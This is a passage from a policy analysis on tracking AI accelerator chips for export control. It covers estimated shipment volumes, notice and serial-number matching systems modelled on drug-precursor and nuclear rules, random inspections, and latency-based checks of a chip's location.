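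A dishonest freight company could report a departure that never happened, and staff at the data center in Johor might be the first to notice that the rack was missing. A crate full of replicas could pass through Singapore with an intact seal and perfect paperwork. To detect such a swap, officials could open a few crates at random or rely on a check of the running machines in Johor. Methods of verifying a chip's location after installation could help if a buyer truthfully confirms delivery but later decides to sell the chips.

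## Whether notices can be handled at the scale of the chip market

Schedule 1 chemicals rarely cross borders, but chip companies ship millions of accelerators a year, so an inspectorate would need software to process almost all of their notices. Its staff would spend most of their time on the reports that did not match.

### How many accelerators companies ship

DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), from a Taiwanese research firm, forecasts shipments of 25.951 million accelerators in 2027, up 64.5 percent from 2026. The 2026 total is therefore:

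25.951 million ÷ 1.645 ≈ 15.8 million

Other estimates agree fairly well with this forecast on Nvidia but not on Google. DIGITIMES's growth rates imply that Nvidia will ship about 7.7 million accelerators in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* reports an estimate of 8.2 million from Fubon Research. The same growth rates imply 3.4 million of Google's own accelerators, called TPUs. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second, which makes about 1.3 million for the two quarters. Google would need more than 2 million from the other two quarters or from other suppliers to reach DIGITIMES's figure, so the forecast may be somewhat high.

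The DIGITIMES figure could also be too low. An expert cited in *China's Domestic Chip Shipments To Surge To 5 Million Unites This Year* (Zafar, 2026) says shipments of Chinese-made chips could reach 5 million in 2026. If DIGITIMES left all of these out, the world total would be nearly 21 million.

Outsiders have to estimate chip sales because companies don't consistently publish them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates mainly on revenue, prices and analysts' reports, and the high end of most of its ranges is about twice the low end. The quarterly figures for 2025 in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* add up to about 9 million chips, with the last quarter incomplete. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that, two months after those figures were compiled, the estimate for one Amazon chip was cut from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Epoch AI had begun using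 Amazon's own disclosures. An inspectorate could plan for 15.8 million chips and correct the figure after its first year of notices.

### What one notice should cover

The table assumes that each of the 15.8 million accelerators moves once.

| One notice covers | Notices from senders | Messages if receivers also confirm | Messages per day | Cases if 1 percent of notices fail to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
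| One accelerator | 15.8 million | 31.6 million | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| A server of eight | 1.97 million | 3.94 million | 10,800 | 19,700 |
| A rack of 72 | 219,000 | 438,000 | 1,200 | 2,190 |
| A consignment of ten racks | 21,900 | 43,800 | 120 | 219 |

The last column makes large consignments look better than they are, because a notice that lists 720 serial numbers has more chances to contain a mistake. Suppose instead that each accelerator has a 0.1 percent chance of a wrong or missing entry, independently of the others. The share of notices with at least one mistake would be:

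one rack: 1 − 0.999⁷² ≈ 7 percent

ten racks: 1 − 0.999⁷²⁰ ≈ 51 percent

That would mean about 15,000 faulty notices a year if companies filed one notice per rack, and 11,000 if they filed one per ten racks. The larger notices would save a lot of form-filling, but would reduce the number of mistakes officials have to follow up by only about a quarter.

Chips also move more than once. If each went from a server builder to a distributor and then to two successive owners, the three transfers would raise the 438,000 rack messages to 1.3 million. Some chips are also sold in units smaller than a rack. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the 72-accelerator rack is by far the most popular form for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but many buyers of the older H100 bought eight-accelerator servers. A small customer today may still buy one server at a time.

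The number of notices will grow quickly. The chips in DIGITIMES's forecast for 2027 would fill 360,000 racks. The number of notices would grow even faster if the rules required one for each fixed amount of computing power. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The number of chips has grown more slowly because each new generation is more powerful.

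### Notice systems for ordinary trade

Governments already exchange tens of thousands of advance notices a year about drug precursors, chemicals that industry uses lawfully and criminals turn into illegal drugs. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body that monitors the UN drug treaties, runs PEN Online, the website for these notices. The exporting government enters a planned shipment, and the importing government can look at it before the goods leave. Officials can use the system to check, suspend or stop suspicious shipments, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office.

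The INCB reports 30,000 to 35,000 notices a year. UN News (2026) reports more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025, with over 190 countries and territories taking part. Chip companies would send more than six times as many rack notices. The treaty requires notice before export but doesn't say how many days before, so the importing government may have little time to react.

Governments have opened only about 85 percent of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since 2006, leaving about 75,000 unread. The share they properly examined is probably lower, because a government can open a notice without checking the buyer.

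Unlisted chemicals have also been a problem for the drug rules, because traffickers switch to substitutes, including "designer precursors" that chemists develop to stay outside the controls. In 2022 the INCB added PEN Online Light, where governments can voluntarily exchange notices about uncontrolled chemicals. The INCB's report for 2024 describes other help for governments, such as a list of possible substitutes. A chip designer can similarly keep a product just below a performance limit, and a chip registry could accept voluntary notices for such products until the rules covered them. The INCB's report for 2023 raised free trade zones as another weak point.

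For high-risk radioactive sources, such as those in some medical and industrial machines, governments require more before each shipment but cover fewer goods. An IAEA code sorts these sources into categories by danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Export and Import of Radioactive Materials* (2005) requires American exporters to notify both the Commission and the importing country before every shipment in Categories 1 and 2. In its guidance, the IAEA asks for seven days' notice. For Category 1, the most dangerous, the importing government must also consent before the Commission will issue an export licence. Many drug precursor shipments, by contrast, leave without a reply from the importing government.

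Members of the public asked the Commission to require notice for Category 3 sources as well. It refused, saying that no international guidance covered those sources and that stricter controls without wider support could impede trade. Someone could therefore collect many smaller sources without any government receiving notice of each shipment. The commenters also wanted proof that shipments had arrived. The Commission replied that recipients already had to confirm receipt to the exporting company. It would be better for a government to receive that confirmation directly.

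Customs services handle the largest volumes, with millions of electronic export filings a year in the United States alone. The deadlines are short, generally 24 hours before loading for sea cargo and two hours before departure for air cargo. The transaction number that an exporter receives proves only that it filed, and filings can be false, as the paperwork was in the Texas smuggling case. Customs systems are therefore good evidence that computers can receive chip notices in bulk, but they don't show that the notices will be accurate.

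### The hours of paperwork

American agencies' estimates of how long their forms take to fill in vary widely. The Federal Register notice for the January 2026 chip rule estimates three minutes for an electronic export filing and 29.7 minutes for a licence application. The estimate for Form 741, the nuclear transaction report, is an hour and a quarter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations* estimates four hours for an advance notice of a nuclear shipment. The next table applies these times to one notice for each of the 219,000 racks, counting 1,800 hours as a year's work.

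| If a chip notice took as long as | Time per notice | Total hours a year | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An electronic export filing | 3 minutes | 11,000 | 6 |
| An export licence application | 29.7 minutes | 108,000 | 60 |
| Form 741 | 75 minutes | 274,000 | 152 |
| A nuclear advance notice | 4 hours | 876,000 | 487 |

Even 487 workers would be a small expense for an industry that sells hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The chip form could probably be closer to the customs filing, because the server builder's computers already hold the serial numbers, the buyer's name and the address. The form would take longer to complete if exporters had to write explanations or attach documents.

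The four-hour figure is a guess about a form that companies rarely use. The Commission expects no advance notices of nuclear exports, imports or domestic shipments in a typical year under this part of its rules. The American nuclear rule is therefore a useful model for wording notices, but it provides no experience of processing them in bulk.

Keeping accounts takes far more time than sending reports. The Commission estimates that each of the four facilities that keep full accounts for the IAEA spends 780 hours a year on them, while each of the few reports counted in the same document takes 0.2 hours. The Commission counts Form 741 and the other regular accounting forms separately. If 1,000 data centers each spent 780 hours a year on chip records, they would need a total of 433 full-time workers. Large operators already track their servers for maintenance and insurance, so they should need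 fewer extra hours. A small company that keeps its inventory in a spreadsheet might find the duty harder.

Officials could run short of time before companies do. The Commission expects to spend 518 hours a year reviewing 22 responses, nearly 24 hours each. If a chip inspectorate spent that long on every rack notice, it would need almost 2,900 people. It would have to reserve such reviews for perhaps one notice in a hundred.

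### Matching chips by serial number

For the rack going from the United States to Johor, matching could work as follows.

1. The chip manufacturer registers each accelerator's serial number after its final factory test.
2. The server builder sends a notice that lists the 72 numbers, the data center, and the planned dates for crating and arrival. Software checks that the manufacturer registered all 72 and that the register shows the builder as their holder.
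3. When the rack leaves, the builder confirms the departure.
4. Technicians in Johor switch the rack on, read the numbers from the running machines and submit them without seeing the builder's list.
5. Software compares the two lists. If they agree, it records the data center as the new holder.
6. If the lists differ, or no confirmation arrives within seven days of the expected date, software sends a query to both companies.
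7. If their answers don't explain the difference within two weeks, an official takes over the case and can ask for documents or send an inspector.

Suppose the Johor data center reports 71 of the expected numbers and one that was not on the builder's list. The software would show one missing accelerator and one unexpected one. Most likely, the builder replaced a faulty accelerator after sending the notice. If the builder still has the faulty one, it can send a photograph and correct the notice. If it doesn't, the official knows which accelerator to look for.

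The comparison needs little computing. At 20 characters each, a year's 15.8 million serial numbers would take up about 316 megabytes. The inspectorate would have more difficulty with the cases that reach step 7. If 2,190 racks a year needed an official and each case took three months to close, about 550 cases would be open at any time. This figure relies on an assumed rate of 1 percent, which may be too low given the precedents. About 5 percent of Schedule 1 transfers lacked one side's notice, and IAEA staff have to match most foreign nuclear transfers by hand.

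Copied serial numbers are a greater danger than mistyped ones. Recent Nvidia data-center chips contain a secret key that can sign messages, and a registry could use this in step 4. The inspectorate would send a random number, each chip would sign it, and software would check the signature against a key from the manufacturer. A replica with a printed serial-number sticker would fail this check, as would a list of serial numbers copied from the packing papers. The method would work only for chips with such keys, so inspectors would still have to visit sites with older models.

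The inspectorate should also visit some sites where everything matches, choosing them at random. The chance of finding at least one fake in a random sample of *n* racks is:

1 − (1 − share of fakes)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the year's racks were fakes, checking 60 would find at least one about 95 percent of the time. If only 0.1 percent were fakes (219 racks, or nearly 16,000 accelerators), 60 checks would find one only 6 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent would take about 3,000 checks, which is about how many field verifications the IAEA carries out in a year, although an inspector could check many racks on one visit.

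### Chips that matching would miss

Software can compare only the chips that somebody has registered. If a manufacturer left 20,000 chips out at step 1 and sold them to a buyer who also didn't report them, no list would show a gap. Inspectors could compare the manufacturer's registrations with deliveries from the factory that made its chips, but some chips always fail testing. If the factory delivered a million chips and 8 percent failed, the manufacturer could hide 20,000 good ones by claiming that 10 percent had failed. To check that claim, inspectors would need to see the failed chips or watch workers destroy them.

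Sales statistics are too rough to reveal an omission of that size. Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 3 million Blackwell accelerators by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's careful estimate from financial data was 2.54 million, or 460,000 fewer. The estimate was that far off even though nobody was hiding chips, so a dishonest manufacturer could probably conceal tens of thousands.

Matching also cannot show whether a casing contains a working chip if nobody has tried to run it. Spare accelerators might stay boxed for a year, and a dishonest sender could replace some with empty casings and sell the real chips elsewhere. The receiver would confirm the numbers on the labels in good faith. The rules could require unused chips to be listed as unverified until someone runs them.

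The same serial number could appear in two places if somebody cloned a label. Software would catch this when both holders reported the number, but a smuggler would make sure that the holder of the real chip reported nothing.

### Fewer or lighter notices

Reporting only yearly totals for each pair of countries would cut the work to a few thousand figures, but officials could no longer tell which chips were missing. Requiring advance notice only for large shipments is a more promising way to reduce the work. Suppose half of the 15.8 million accelerators went to big operators in shipments of 100 racks, and the other half went to small buyers one server at a time.

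| Type of sale | Accelerators | Notices |
|---|---|---|
| Consignments of 100 racks | 7.9 million | 1,100 |
| Single servers of eight | 7.9 million | 986,000 |

Exempting single servers would remove 99.9 percent of the notices, but officials would get no advance notice for half of the chips. Small sellers should still report serial numbers after delivery, perhaps in one file each week.

Officials could also vary the duty by risk, as the European Union does for hazardous chemicals. According to the Council of the EU, exporters of some listed chemicals only have to notify the importing country, while exporters of others generally need its explicit consent. The duties also apply to mixtures that contain enough of a listed chemical to need a warning label. A chip rule would similarly have to cover servers and boards that contain accelerators, whatever the seller calls them.

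The risk of a chip shipment could depend on the buyer as well as the product. A first-time buyer, a delivery to a free zone or a payment from an unrelated company could each trigger a longer notice period. None of these proves smuggling, and smugglers would learn to avoid them if officials published the exact list, so the inspectorate should also pick some low-risk shipments at random.

Trusted operators could receive lighter treatment. For radioactive sources, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission intended to give exporters broad licences covering several years and many shipments if the recipients were well known and their countries had mature regulators. For some exports to new recipients, it planned to issue licences that covered only a single shipment. Exporters with broad licences still had to give notice of every shipment.

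This approach suits the chip market because a few companies account for much of the volume. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia and Google to supply 66 percent of accelerators in 2027. Google uses many of its TPUs in its own data centers, so it could give notice of thousands of chips in one weekly file. An approved operator might have to give only one day's notice instead of 14 days'.

Approval as a trusted operator would also make a company more attractive to smugglers. Megaspeed was a multibillion-dollar customer before governments began investigating it, and its size alone might have qualified it for trusted status. Trusted operators should still report every serial number and accept random visits, and the inspectorate should suspend a company's status if it can't explain a mismatch.

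### Chips that report their location

The usual way to check an installed chip's location is to time its answer to a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If an accelerator supposedly in Johor responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 kilometres of that server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The chip must also sign its response with its secret key, or the smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to respond in its place.

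Members of both houses of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip was somewhere other than its authorised location. This duty resembles the IAEA's special reports more than routine transfer notifications, because it applies only when something seems to have gone wrong.

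In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-center operators monitor their accelerators, including their location. An honest operator could use it to find missing equipment or to satisfy a regulator. Smugglers would not install it, so it would help enforcement only if a law or a sales contract required it. Google and Huawei would have to build something similar for their own chips to be covered.

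Critics worry that a tracking feature could give outsiders a way into the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors and argued that a built-in "kill switch" would help hackers. This is a good argument against letting anyone disable chips remotely, but a location check does not need a kill switch. The rules could forbid kill switches and let independent experts examine the code. Some risk would remain, because any software that answers messages from outside can have flaws.

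The privacy objection is weaker if the owner has already reported the chip's address in a notice. The check could then report only whether the chip is within, say, 400 kilometres of Singapore. Also recording how busy the chip was or which customer was using it would be more intrusive, and the inspectorate would not need that information to find a missing rack.

Reliability may be the hardest problem in practice. A slow response could mean the chip is in China, the network is congested or a firewall has delayed the message. Some data centers keep their machines off the internet for security. If the inspectorate checked 15.8 million accelerators every week and 0.1 percent failed for innocent reasons, it would receive 15,800 false alarms a week. Software could group these by building, because 5,000 chips that fail in the same minute probably share a network fault. It could also repeat the test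 for a few days before raising an alarm.

A chip that is switched off cannot respond, so the inspectorate would need the transfer records to work out why it had stopped responding. If the data center had reported sending the rack for repair, officials could wait for it to come back. If the 72 accelerators in Johor stopped responding and nobody had reported a repair, sale or move, an inspector could visit the building and ask to see them.
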